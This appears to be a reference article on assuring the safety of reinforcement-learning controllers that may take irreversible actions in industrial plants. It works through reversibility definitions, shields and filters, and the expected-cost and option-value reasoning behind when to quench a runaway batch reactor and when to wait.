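# Safety assurance for learned controllers that take irreversible actions in industrial control systems

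## Industrial control systems and the place of learned controllers in them

An industrial control system is the set of sensors, controllers, networks and actuators that runs a physical process such as a refinery, a water works or a power grid. For most of their history, these systems have followed rules written by engineers. Some operators have now added learned controllers, which choose actions from measurements using a mapping produced by machine learning. Much of what these controllers do is easy to correct. If one sets a temperature slightly too high, for example, it or an operator can lower it again. But quenching a reaction, tripping a generating unit or cutting off customers to save a grid cannot be undone in the next control cycle. Safety assurance in this setting means having good grounds in advance for leaving such actions to a learned controller.

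### How control works in a plant

The basic unit of industrial control is the loop, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). Operational technology is programmable equipment that acts on the physical world, including industrial control systems and building automation. In a control loop, a sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares it with a setpoint, the value the operators want, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, breaker or motor, then makes the correction. For example, if a vessel should be at 80 °C and the sensor reads 83 °C, the controller opens the cooling valve slightly further. The cycle then repeats. Each cycle takes from milliseconds to minutes.

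The most common rule for the correction is proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which adds three terms based on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. An engineer can tune the rule by setting three numbers and can work out what correction it will make. It often runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that stores user-written instructions for logic, timing, counting and PID control.

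A supervisory system sits above the individual control loops. In a refinery or chemical plant, this is usually a distributed control system (DCS), which sends setpoints to the field controllers and collects their data. For equipment spread over long distances, such as a pipeline or transmission grid, operators use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA), in which a control centre polls remote sites, for example every 5 or 60 seconds. With either system, operators watch the process on screens, where they can also change setpoints and control parameters.

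A plant that can hurt people often has a safety instrumented system in addition to its ordinary controls. This system has its own sensors, logic and final elements, such as shut-off valves, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a predetermined threshold. Engineers call this action a trip. NIST notes that the system is often independent of the ordinary controls, so that a failure in them does not disable the protection, and that older designs had no connection to the rest of the control system. Some newer designs exchange data with it but must still meet the same international standard, IEC 61511. The system is deliberately simple. An engineer can test a fixed threshold on a measured quantity in isolation, and the threshold does not depend on how capable or faulty the ordinary controller is.

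### The layers, and where machine learning sits

Engineers commonly draw these parts as a stack called the Purdue model, with the physical equipment at the bottom and the office network at the top. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies list established and potential uses of AI at each level. The table condenses their list.

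| Level | What sits there | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Source of training data for predictive models |
| 1: local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state |
| 2: local supervision | SCADA, DCS, operator screens | Early signs of equipment faults, with an alert to the operator |
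| 3: site-wide supervision | Databases of past measurements, production management | Maintenance forecasts and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Office and company-wide IT | Large language models and agents for workflow; analysis of exported plant data |

Predictive models are typical at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5. Most of the entries describe prediction or detection, after which a person decides what to do. Fewer describe control in the strict sense. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the research into AI that estimates the condition of the process, AI that computes control actions, and AI that helps engineers write and maintain control programs. Learned controllers belong to the second group.

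The line between programmed and learned controllers is less clear than it was. Liu and colleagues had agents built on a language model write, install and revise the control program of a small sorting station with a conveyor and a robot arm. The resulting program was ordinary logic, a sequence of defined states that a person could inspect, so assuring it is largely a matter of checking code. A learned controller may have no such logic to read, because its mapping from inputs to outputs lies in the fitted parameters of a model, often a neural network.

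### Reinforcement learning

The learned controllers in the cases below were all trained by reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning has a small vocabulary, and *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) has a concrete example of each term. The team, from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane, trained a controller for the machines that chill water for air conditioning in large buildings.

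The *state* describes the plant on which the controller acts. Here it consisted of 50 values, including temperatures, water flow rates and whether each machine was on, recorded every five minutes. The *action* is what the controller can choose, in this case twelve values covering setpoints and on/off commands. The *reward* is a number that scores each step. Here it was the negative of the energy consumed in the five minutes, so using less energy gave a higher reward. The *policy* is the rule that assigns an action to every state, and training produces it. Luo and colleagues note in a footnote that they call their 50 readings the state although the readings may not contain everything that determines what the plant does next. This usage is normal in the field, but the possibility of missing information matters a good deal for a safety argument.

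Training does not aim at the reward of a single step, because an action that saves energy now may cost more an hour later. It aims at the return, the sum of all rewards to come,

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. To maximise it, many methods estimate a function Q(s, a): the return to expect after taking action a in state s and following the current policy from then on. The algorithm then alternates between two steps. It improves its estimate of Q from experience, and it changes the policy so that in each state it picks the action with the highest Q. After enough rounds the policy may be better than anything the designers could have written by hand.

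Designers choose the reward. In *DeepThermal*, a system for coal-fired power stations, Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave combustion efficiency a weight of 0.8 and reducing nitrogen oxides a weight of 0.2, because efficiency was the main concern at many plants. They handled safety limits on load, pressure and temperature separately, as costs. A consequence left out of both the reward and the limits has no influence on the policy.

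Trial and error is also risky on a working plant, because a controller in training tries some actions at random to find out what they do, and one of them may break something. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simplified simulation of a gas turbine in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, a study led from Siemens. More fuel gives more power, but it also feeds a "humming" in the combustion chamber that can damage the machine. At each step the humming is multiplied by twice the fuel level, which lies between 0 and 1, and the controller can lower the fuel by only 0.05 at a time. At a fuel level of 0.9 and a humming of 0.8, their equations give a reward of about 3.2, out of a possible 3.6 or so. This high reward gives no sign that damage is already unavoidable. Even if the controller cuts the fuel at every step from then on, the humming grows almost tenfold and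 passes the threshold for damage.

Developers therefore usually train in a simulator, where mistakes do no real damage, and the quality of the controller depends on how closely the simulator resembles the plant. Zhan and colleagues explain that they could not build a faithful simulator of their boilers for several reasons. Parts of a boiler are too hot, or under too much pressure, for sensors to capture everything that happens there. Coal chemistry and outside temperature vary. Equipment also wears, so records more than a year or two old may no longer match the boiler's current behavior. They instead fitted a neural network to one or two years of operating data, typically one to two million records, and used it as an approximate simulator. During training, they discarded simulated steps where the network's output was unstable and reduced the reward for steps that were far from anything in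 the records.

These precautions are sensible, but they cannot supply data on events that never happened. Operators work to keep a plant away from dangerous conditions, so its records are likely to have the least data on the conditions that call for emergency action. Training on the real plant has the same problem. Luo and colleagues retrained every day on data from each building instead of using a detailed physical model of it. This gave them about 10,000 examples a month, but those examples also came from a system in normal service.

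### Degrees of authority

The harm a bad policy can do depends on what the plant allows it to influence. *Why Protecting the AI Is Not the Same as Protecting the Process* (Koelemij, 2026) draws a useful distinction between capability and authority. Koelemij argues that a system that understands a reactor is not necessarily dangerous, but one that can influence it may be. This is a practitioner's opinion, based on more than 45 years in process automation. It helps to separate four degrees of authority: advising an operator, changing a setpoint, moving an actuator and triggering a trip.

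DeepThermal reads live sensor data from a boiler and displays recommended valve and baffle settings, but operators adjust the combustion themselves. Zhan and colleagues report that four large coal-fired power stations in China have installed it. The operators are an imperfect barrier between its recommendations and the boiler because, as Koelemij observes, advice changes what operators do.

The cooling controller of Luo and colleagues changes setpoints by sending target values to the building management system, which runs its own safety checks and may alter an action before passing it on. Conventional controllers then work to reach the targets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes how the agent hands control back to the building's rule-based program when it finds no safe action. The survey treats the evidence with caution because it consists of two field experiments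 and no lasting rollout. The agent could also switch machines on and off, so even here the boundary between changing a setpoint and operating equipment directly is not sharp.

A learned controller directly operates two valves at a chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The valves govern the liquid level in the column and the supply of heat. Operators used to set them by hand because conventional automation had failed to handle them. According to the vendor's own account, Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the controller first learned on a simulator of the plant. Operators then typed its proposed valve positions into the control system before it began moving the valves directly. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023 (Yokogawa, 2023). The plant kept its safety instrumentation, and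 staff could stop the AI and return to normal control. In the early weeks, some telephoned their manager to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

In the Yokkaichi case, the controller first gave advice and later operated the valves itself. The model was refined in between, but its authority to act came from the connection to the valves and somebody's decision to allow it, rather than from the model itself.

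None of the learned controllers in these three cases had authority over a trip. The closest example is CISA's entry for local controllers, which describes models that help maintain a known safe state but does not name a plant. Koelemij argues that AI may optimise and advise but should have no power to change trip settings, modify shutdown logic or bypass a safeguard. He also expects economic pressure to push AI towards more authority in hazardous plants. If he is right, someone will eventually propose a learned controller for an emergency action.

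### The quench example

The following example of such a proposal is invented, and its figures are illustrative. A chemical company makes a product in a batch reactor, a vessel that workers fill, run and empty for each batch. The reaction is exothermic, meaning it gives off heat, and a cooling jacket carries the heat away. If heat builds up faster than the jacket can remove it, the reaction speeds up and gives off still more heat. This process is called a runaway, and it can burst the vessel.

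Opening the reactor's quench valve floods the vessel with a cold liquid that stops the reaction but always ruins the batch. A learned controller reads the temperatures, pressure and coolant flow, and it may open the valve. Losing the batch counts as a loss of 1 unit, and an unquenched runaway counts as a loss of 50.

Three methods come up most often as assurance for irreversible actions. Safe reinforcement learning sets limits on harm during the controller's training, its operation, or both. State-estimate checks compare sensor readings with the values predicted by a model of the plant, to detect when the estimate of the plant's state is wrong. Post-hoc explanation describes the controller's decision after it is made, for instance by scoring how much each input contributed.

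## What makes an industrial action irreversible

By the morning after the quench, workers have cleaned and refilled the reactor and brought a new batch to the temperature of the old one, so it is no longer obvious that the quench was irreversible. Whether they have undone it depends on what has to be restored, how soon and at what cost. A rule that restricts irreversible actions must specify all three.

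### A definition with three limits

Reinforcement learning usually treats a plant as a Markov decision process. This is a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the states that may follow. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Suppose the plant is in state s and the controller takes action a. Let R be the highest probability, over all policies, of bringing the plant back to s within time T at a total cost of at most C:

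R(s, a; T, C) = max over π of P(return to s within T at cost ≤ C | s, a, then follow π)

The action is irreversible to degree (p, T, C) if R is less than p.

*There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret et al., 2021) defines an action's degree of reversibility as the highest probability with which any policy returns to the earlier state, either within K steps or with no limit on steps. Research on automated planning adds a cost limit. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) counts an action as reversible only if it can be undone within a stated budget, because recovery may be possible in principle but long, expensive or disruptive.

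The quench example shows how much the limits matter. Suppose, again with illustrative figures, that a crew needs 12 hours to clean the vessel and bring a replacement batch to the same point. Each attempt costs 1 unit, the value of one batch, and succeeds with probability 0.95 regardless of earlier attempts.

| Time allowed (T) | Cost allowed (C) | Best probability of return | Verdict at p = 0.9 | Verdict at p = 0.99 |
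|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2 units | 0 | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| 24 hours | 0.5 units | 0 | Irreversible | Irreversible |
| 12 hours | 1 unit | 0.95 | Reversible | Irreversible |
| 24 hours | 2 units | 0.9975 | Reversible | Reversible |

A limit of one hour is too short for any crew, and a limit of half a unit does not cover a batch. Doubling the limits of 12 hours and 1 unit allows a second attempt, which raises the probability of return to 1 − 0.05². Loosening the limits can change an action's classification from irreversible to reversible but never the other way, because every method of recovery that met the old limits also meets the new ones.

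No finite budget makes the return certain, since any number of replacement batches could fail in a row. Canonaco and colleagues illustrate this problem with a shopping program that places an order. If the item has already shipped, getting back to a full cart takes at least 12 units of budget, 10 to return the item and 1 each to search again and add it to the cart. But the item may sell out at each attempt to add it, so the worst case has no upper bound. They therefore distinguish a weak budget, which covers the successful recovery that uses the fewest units, from a strong budget, which covers the worst case. A small weak budget shows only that a recovery using few units is possible. Their planning models contain no probabilities, but where a plant has good estimates of them, p gives a requirement between the weak and strong ones.

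The formula does not specify what counts as the earlier state. Continuous measurements almost never repeat exactly, so engineers have to choose which variables to compare and a tolerance for each. A replacement batch can count as a return to the earlier state if the list includes only temperature, level and concentration, but not if it also includes the identity of the material, however wide the tolerances.

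The other choice is whose actions count as part of a policy. *When to Ask for Help* (Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, 2022) calls a state irreversible if the learning system cannot recover from it without outside help, as when a robot arm pushes an object off a table. By that standard every quench is irreversible, because the controller cannot clean a vessel. The tabulated verdicts hold only if the crew's work counts as part of the policy.

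### Unsafe, severe and final actions

An action is unsafe if its probability of harm is too high, severe if the harm is large, and final if it leaves the controller nothing more to decide. An irreversible action need not be any of these. A technician who tests a small sample of product and then discards it cannot put it back, but the loss does not matter. The quench is irreversible but not final, because someone must still watch the vessel and make sure that the reaction has stopped.

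Reversible actions can also be dangerous. Suppose the learned controller closes the reactor's cooling valve for thirty seconds and then reopens it, and that the temperature recovers in 99 cases out of 100 but the reaction runs away in the other. The action is reversible at p = 0.95. With a loss of 50 units for a runaway, its expected loss is still 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units, or half a batch. The probability p measures only how often the plant recovers, not what happens when it doesn't.

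Restoring the plant does not repair the damage done in the meantime. An operator can reconnect a factory ten minutes after cutting off its power, but metal that has solidified in one of its furnaces stays solid.

Doing nothing can also be irreversible. In a Markov decision process, leaving the quench valve shut is an action, and the controller chooses it at almost every step. Above some temperature, the reaction gives off heat faster than the quench liquid can absorb it. If the controller waits until the reactor passes that temperature, no later action can save the vessel. The gas-turbine simulation of Hans and colleagues has a similar point of no return. Waiting may bring better information, but waiting past this point leaves no chance to act on it. Safety reviewers can easily miss such omissions because an event log has no entry for a valve that stayed shut.

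### Five industrial actions

The next table applies the definition to five actions, with a one-hour limit, a generous budget and maintenance crews' work included. The recovery times are illustrative orders of magnitude. A real assessment would take them from the plant's restart procedures and outage records.

| Action | What a return requires | Illustrative time | Verdict at T = 1 hour |
|---|---|---|---|
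| Opening a breaker on a healthy line | Checking that conditions on both sides match, then closing it | Seconds to minutes | Reversible |
| Shedding electrical load | Finding enough generation, then reconnecting customers in stages | Minutes to hours | Depends on reserves |
| Tripping a steam turbine | Restarting it slowly enough to protect the hot metal | Hours | Irreversible |
| Bursting a rupture disc | Making the vessel safe and fitting a new disc | Hours to a day | Irreversible |
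| Quenching the batch | Cleaning, refilling and running a replacement | 12 hours | Irreversible |

If T were 24 hours, most of these verdicts would change to reversible, so labeling an action irreversible is of little use without stating T. A sensible T depends on how long the people and processes that rely on the plant can do without it. For example, a hospital on a grid that is shedding load may be able to do without grid power until its backup generators run out of fuel.

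Whether an action is irreversible also depends on the state of the plant. Opening a breaker on a lightly loaded network is routine. If the same breaker carries power that the neighbouring lines cannot take over, opening it may overload them one after another, and closing it again will not restore them. A permanent list of irreversible commands would not distinguish these cases, since the command is the same in both.

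A rupture disc is a thin membrane that bursts at a set pressure to relieve a vessel, and it works only once. A controller contributes to the burst only indirectly, through an earlier valve movement that let the pressure build up. That movement may have looked easy to correct at the time.

### Learning reversibility from the order of events

Calculating R exactly requires a model of the plant and a search over policies. Grinsztajn and colleagues proposed a substitute that needs only records of what happened. Ferret (2021), in *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning*, explains the idea with two falling objects. A glass that drops from a table and shatters is always on the table first and on the floor afterwards. A rubber ball bounces back, so records show it moving from floor to table about as often as from table to floor. If two observations always occur in the same order,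 the step between them is probably hard to undo.

The training procedure takes two observations from the same record, no more than a fixed number of steps apart, and shuffles them. A neural network learns to predict which came first, with the recorded times as labels, so nobody has to label the data by hand. The trained network gives a precedence score ψ(x, x′), the estimated probability that x′ comes after x. If an action leads from x to x′ and ψ(x, x′) exceeds a chosen threshold, the method classifies the step as irreversible. A threshold near 1 flags only the clearest cases, while one just above 0.5 also flags steps that are merely hard to reverse.

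For an action, the method uses the reverse score, which is the probability that the old state comes after the new one. Grinsztajn and colleagues prove that this score is at least half the true probability of return under the policy that produced the data. A score near zero therefore means that this policy rarely undoes the action, though a better policy might undo it easily. To extend the result to every policy, they assume that the policy that produced the data tries each action in each state with probability greater than some ρ. The score is then at least ρᴷ/2 times the degree of reversibility within K steps. With ρ = 0.1 and K = 10, that factor is 5 × 10⁻¹¹, so the guarantee is of almost no practical use for long recoveries.

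They built two controllers on the score:

- *Reversibility-Aware Exploration* (RAE) subtracts a penalty from the reward when a step looks irreversible. The controller may still take the step if the benefit is large enough.
- *Reversibility-Aware Control* (RAC) is a filter, and so a simple kind of shield. If the policy proposes an action with too low a reversibility score, the filter rejects it and draws again until an action passes.

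The tests were all small simulations. In one, a cart has to keep a pole balanced for up to 50,000 steps. A policy that chose actions at random, with the RAC filter set to a threshold of 0.4, lasted all 50,000 steps, while two standard learning algorithms lasted at most 1,152 and 2,801. The filter had learned only from random attempts that lasted 20 steps on average. In another test, the controller had to cross a field without spoiling the grass. With the filter, it never spoiled any grass during training, but it learned more slowly.

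Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, was harder. Only about 1% of moves are irreversible, and some moves that look permanent can be undone. In one position, undoing a push against a wall takes at least 17 moves, so the push would count as irreversible with a limit of 10 steps but not with a limit of 30. An existing learning algorithm with the RAE penalty solved virtually all of 1,000 levels. Ferret estimates that about half of the levels require at least one irreversible move, since a target may lie against a wall. A perfect RAC filter would make those levels unsolvable.

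The method would be even less reliable with industrial records. Grinsztajn and colleagues warn that if a policy always visits one state before another, the network will learn that order even where going back is easy. A batch plant is close to the worst case because it repeats the same sequence of heating, reaction and cooling every time, so ordinary steps may look as irreversible as a quench.

### PAINT and the request for help

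PAINT (proactive agent interventions), a system by Xie and colleagues, learns from a modest number of labels that mark states as reversible or irreversible, and it calls a person when it appears to be stuck.

If a state is irreversible without help, so is every later state in the record. Each record therefore has at most one point where reversible turns into irreversible, and a binary search can find it. The search labels the middle state, discards the half whose labels follow from that one, and repeats, so a record of 500 steps needs about nine labels instead of 500.

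The labels train a classifier that estimates whether the system can still recover. During training, any step into an irreversible state receives a reward below the task's minimum. When the classifier's estimate falls below 0.5, the system requests a reset, and a person returns the environment to a starting state and supplies the next set of labels. Xie and colleagues tested this method five times on each of four simulated tasks.

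| Task | Irreversible event | Labels used (average) | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | On a fixed schedule |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it outside a marked area | 1,021 | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | 124 |
| Two-legged runner | Flipping onto its back | 8,748 | About 750 |

Earlier safe-learning methods needed a label for every state, or 200,000 labels in the maze and 3 million for the runner. PAINT also needed far fewer resets in the mug and peg tasks than a version of RAE that could request help.

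These savings matter in a laboratory, where a person can reset the system by picking up a mug. PAINT sends its request once the system appears stuck. In a reactor, that would be after the runaway had passed the point of no return, when a person could no longer reset it. Xie and colleagues also assume that the best policy stays among states from which the system can return to the start. That assumption fails for a plant where the best response is sometimes a quench.

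### Newer estimators and tests

Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, criticise the method of Grinsztajn and colleagues for overfitting to the policy in the data, using a fixed time window, applying one threshold everywhere and having no way to undo a bad step. Their replacement counts how often the system returns to a state within K steps of leaving it. It also rolls the system back to its previous state when an action turns out much worse than expected. In a grid world with a cliff along one edge, this reduced falls off the cliff by more than 99.8%.

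Their comparisons show that the rollback is critical to these gains, which makes the result hard to transfer to a plant. A simulator can restore its previous state by copying a few numbers, but a reactor has no equivalent operation, which is why some of its actions are irreversible. The counting method is easier to transfer, provided that engineers decide which measurements are close enough to count as a return to an earlier state.

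*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) instead uses the simulator's ability to save and restore states to measure irreversibility. In simulated robot tasks, it saves a state, runs recovery routines designed for the task, and labels the state irreversible if none of them finds a way back. It may label some reversible states irreversible, because a search can miss a route. The labels are still a more reliable standard than the order of events, which cannot help when a system is at rest. Neither an object lying out of reach on the floor nor one resting safely on a table changes from one moment to the next, so a network that compares successive observations cannot tell the two apart, although it may still flag the fall.

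Shaik and Venkataraman also built a shield that takes over when the estimated chance of recovery drops too low. In a navigation task with a trap on the route, it reduced the share of trapped runs from 63% to zero with a small trap and from 85% to 21% with a medium-sized one. With a larger trap, it made almost no difference (88% against 89%). A shield with perfect knowledge of which states were recoverable avoided the trap at every size, but it never reached the goal at the two largest sizes.

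The result most relevant to a runaway involves a robot arm and a cube sliding towards the edge of a table. The learned detector scored 0.976 at predicting falls, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet about 95% of the cubes fell whether there was no shield, the learned shield or the perfect one, because the arm could not reach around to block them. An accurate warning helps only if some action can still prevent the harm, and in the reactor that action is the quench.

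### Filtering out the quench

Suppose the chemical company adds an RAC filter to the learned controller and trains the filter on records in which no quenched batch recovered. A runaway begins and the controller proposes to open the valve. The filter rejects the proposal and draws again until an action passes, most likely one that leaves the valve shut. This saves a batch worth 1 unit but exposes the plant to a loss of 50. If the filter correctly classes waiting as irreversible too, no action passes, and the designers need another rule for choosing one.

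A penalty still lets the controller use the quench, but too rarely. If only the quench carries a penalty, of 4 units, the total loss assigned to opening the valve rises from 1 unit to 5, and the controller won't open it until a runaway is five times as likely as the real losses would require. PAINT's training rule assigns the same low value to every irreversible state, so it wrongly treats a ruined batch as being as bad as a burst vessel.

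Grinsztajn and colleagues recognise that irreversibility can be good when it "takes risk away for good", and they note that a designer could turn the penalty into a bonus. The designer would still have to decide when the bonus should apply. For the reactor, that depends on how likely a runaway is, whether the quench will stop it and how the two losses compare, none of which a reversibility score measures.

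Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an action without an acceptable strong budget may call for human approval. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, go further and would give AI no authority over any decision with a large expected cost of reversal, including shutting down critical infrastructure. Their argument is theoretical and rests partly on how risk accumulates over repeated actions. If each of N independent actions has probability q of contributing to an irreversible loss, the probability of at least one such loss is 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ. For a controller that acts every five minutes, a q of one in a million gives about a 10% chance of such a loss in a year.

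That is a good reason to be wary of giving a learned controller wide authority. But Shu and Wei's examples are all actions, such as a shutdown or the use of force, and don't include failures to act. Their rule would prevent the learned controller from opening the quench valve, though a conventional trip with a fixed threshold still could. The rule protects the reactor only if that trip, or an operator with enough time, can be relied on to open the valve.

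## What must be shown to justify an irreversible action

Suppose the learned controller opens the quench valve and ruins a batch. To justify that action, the plant operator must show that opening the valve was right given the evidence available at the time. Whether the controller is safe on average and why it opened the valve are separate questions that each need different evidence, and answering them cannot justify the action.

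### Average safety, explanation and justification

Average safety is a property of the policy. Developers measure it by running the controller on many real or simulated batches and averaging the losses. Most machine learning aims to minimise such an average. Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, give two reasons why a low average may not establish safety. The training data may differ from the cases the system later handles. A system that makes only a few critical decisions may also do much worse on those few than its long-run average suggests, even if the average is correct. If one batch in 10,000 runs away, a controller that never opens the valve is right on the other 9,999 but wrong whenever the valve is needed. Lavi (2026), in *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, likewise distinguishes certifying a system's behaviour over many cases from deciding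 whether a particular action should go ahead.

An explanation of how the controller reached its decision does not show that the decision was right. Suppose one thermometer sticks at a high value while the others show a normal temperature, and the controller quenches because of the faulty reading. An explanation that names this reading as the main reason would be accurate, but the quench would still be a mistake. An explanation may also be inaccurate. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that an interpretation produced afterwards for a complex model is not the rule the model used to make its prediction.

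An irreversible action is justified if the evidence supported it over the alternatives, regardless of how things turned out. In the quench example, if the chance of a runaway is 5% and the valve must open now or not at all, the losses favour opening it, even though 19 out of 20 such quenches will prove unnecessary. An investigator therefore has to reconstruct what the controller could have known at the time.

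### Five claims

Five claims together would justify an irreversible action. The list is this reference's own, not part of an industrial standard.

1. The plant is in the reported state.
2. The forecasts of what will happen with and without the action are sound.
3. No reversible alternative, including waiting, is better.
4. Claims 1 to 3 still hold when the command takes effect.
5. An accountable party has authorised this kind of action in these conditions.

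The stuck thermometer is a failure of claim 1. Claim 2 is harder to check because it involves two forecasts, and the plant can follow only one. After a quench, nobody can observe what the batch would have done without it. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, describe a similar problem in AI assistants, where early or decisive action can remove the evidence that the system had misunderstood the situation. They also warn that low uncertainty does not show that a model is adequate, because the model may leave out something important. For example, a controller whose model has no variable for contaminated raw material might confidently estimate a 1% chance of a runaway and be badly wrong.

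Claim 3 requires searching the other options, such as increasing the coolant flow or slowing the feed. Claim 4 requires a last-moment check because measurements go out of date and valves take time to move. By the time the quench liquid arrives, the batch may have recovered, or it may be too late to save it.

Claim 5 is about responsibility. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that some tasks need a named person to answer for the outcome even if a machine could easily do the work. For the quench, that person could be a plant manager who approves, in writing, the conditions under which the controller may open the valve.

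Evidence for claim 5 has to include the routes by which a command can reach the valve, because written approval does not determine who can open it. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (Wu, Wang and Zhang, 2026), a security company's preprint that has not been peer reviewed, distinguishes permission to act from the power to make the action happen. An engineer who can update the controller's software may be able to open the valve without anyone's approval, and an approved command may have no effect because another system blocks it. The paper also treats two components as one if the same party controls both, so a second approval adds little when one administrator can issue both approvals.

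### When to quench and when to wait

The quench example shows how claims 2 and 3 work. As before, suppose for illustration that a ruined batch costs 1 unit and an unquenched runaway costs 50. Let p be the probability that a runaway has begun, and assume that an immediate quench always works. Quenching now costs 1 unit whether or not a runaway has begun, while never quenching has an expected cost of 50p. Quenching now is therefore better than never quenching when p is above 0.02.

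The controller can also wait. Suppose p is 0.05 and one more minute of readings will settle whether the runaway is real. If it is a false alarm, the valve stays shut and the company loses nothing. If it is real, the controller opens the valve and loses the batch, but the late quench fails in a share q of real runaways, and then the company loses the vessel too. The expected cost of waiting is

p × (1 + 50q)

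At q = 0.1, the figure for waiting is 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 units, compared with 1 for quenching now and 2.5 for never quenching. Waiting stays below quenching now until q reaches 0.38. The table repeats the calculation for other values of p.

| Chance of a runaway (p) | Never quench | Quench now | Wait a minute, with q = 0.1 | Waiting beats quenching now if q is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1 | 1 | 0.12 | 0.98 |
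| 0.05 | 2.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 1 | 3 | 0.02 |

At q = 0.1, being able to wait raises the threshold for an immediate quench from p = 0.02 to about p = 0.17. A controller that always quenched above 0.02 would ruin many healthy batches. But if the controller estimated p at 0.05 when it was 0.2, it would wait when it should have quenched, so the comparison in claim 3 depends on the accuracy of the forecast in claim 2.

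The calculation also assumes that the readings from the extra minute are always right. Suppose instead that they miss a share m of real runaways, and the valve stays shut in those cases. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, the expected loss from waiting becomes 0.3(1 − m) + 2.5m. This exceeds 1, making waiting the worse choice, if the readings miss more than about 32% of real runaways.

If the readings provide no information, the controller's best action after waiting is still to quench. Waiting and then quenching costs 1 + 50pq, or 1.25 units, which is worse than quenching at once. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on cost-benefit analysis, likewise states that delay gains nothing if further information cannot resolve the ignorance. Anyone who argues for waiting must therefore show that the next minute's readings can be used to distinguish a runaway from a false alarm.

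### Option value

Economists have studied this kind of choice since the 1970s. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs lowers its net benefit in some important cases, so an efficient policy would restrict the activity to some degree. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, examined a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their expected values choose irreversible options too often, even if they are indifferent to risk. Correcting this error means committing less when more information is on the way, which economists call the irreversibility effect.

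The error in the quench example comes from ignoring the controller's ability to decide later. A controller that assumes it will learn nothing beyond p = 0.05 compares the expected costs of quenching now (1 unit), quenching in a minute regardless (1.25) and never quenching (2.5), so it quenches now. A controller that expects to learn more and respond to it compares quenching now at 1 with waiting at 0.3, so it waits. Both controllers minimise expected cost over the options they compare.

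*Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1986) shows how to measure the difference by calculating how much future information is worth after each choice and subtracting one value from the other. If the controller waits, the information reduces the expected cost from 1.25 to 0.3, so it is worth 0.95 units. If the controller quenches now, the information is worth nothing because it can no longer change the decision. The difference, 0.95 units, is the quasi-option value of waiting.

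*Investment under Uncertainty* (Dixit and Pindyck, 1994) applies similar reasoning to companies deciding whether and when to buy equipment or develop products. In Li's summary of their theory, an irreversible commitment is like exercising a financial option because it uses up the freedom to decide later. *What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) distinguishes Dixit and Pindyck's option value from the quasi-option value of Arrow, Fisher, Hanemann and Henry. In the quench example, learning is worth 0.95 units, but being able to postpone the decision saves only 0.7 because the delay adds 0.25 units of risk. Subtracting 0.95 rather than 0.7 from the loss from quenching now would overstate the case for waiting.

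Some evidence suggests that people respond to future information in this way. Rauchs and Willinger (1996), in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, report strong support for Henry's result in their subjects' choices. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* suggests that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised but fails when decision-makers are very unwilling to exchange benefits in one period for benefits in another.

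Li draws the stronger conclusion that AI systems built to maximise expected value will systematically commit too early. This criticism is fair for a system that treats each decision as a one-off calculation, but not for expected-value reasoning in general, because the 0.3 units for waiting is itself an expected loss. Reinforcement learning counts later rewards, so it can in principle learn when waiting is better. To do so, it needs training examples in which waiting brought useful information in time. Most of these would have to come from a simulator, since plant records contain few near-runaways.

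### When waiting cannot be undone

Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied irreversible actions, such as developing wild land. Fisher and Hanemann studied the opposite case, in which failing to act is the irreversible choice. A lake may never recover if a government leaves pollution unchecked, but the government can drop pollution controls it later finds unnecessary.

A period is critical if the decision-maker expects that, without action in that period, acting later will never be worthwhile, whatever new information arrives. Information that comes after the critical period is then worthless to someone who waited, but it may still be valuable to someone who acted, so the prospect of learning strengthens the case for acting. A later action may still be physically possible. For example, an operator may still be able to open the quench valve after the critical period but would have no reason to.

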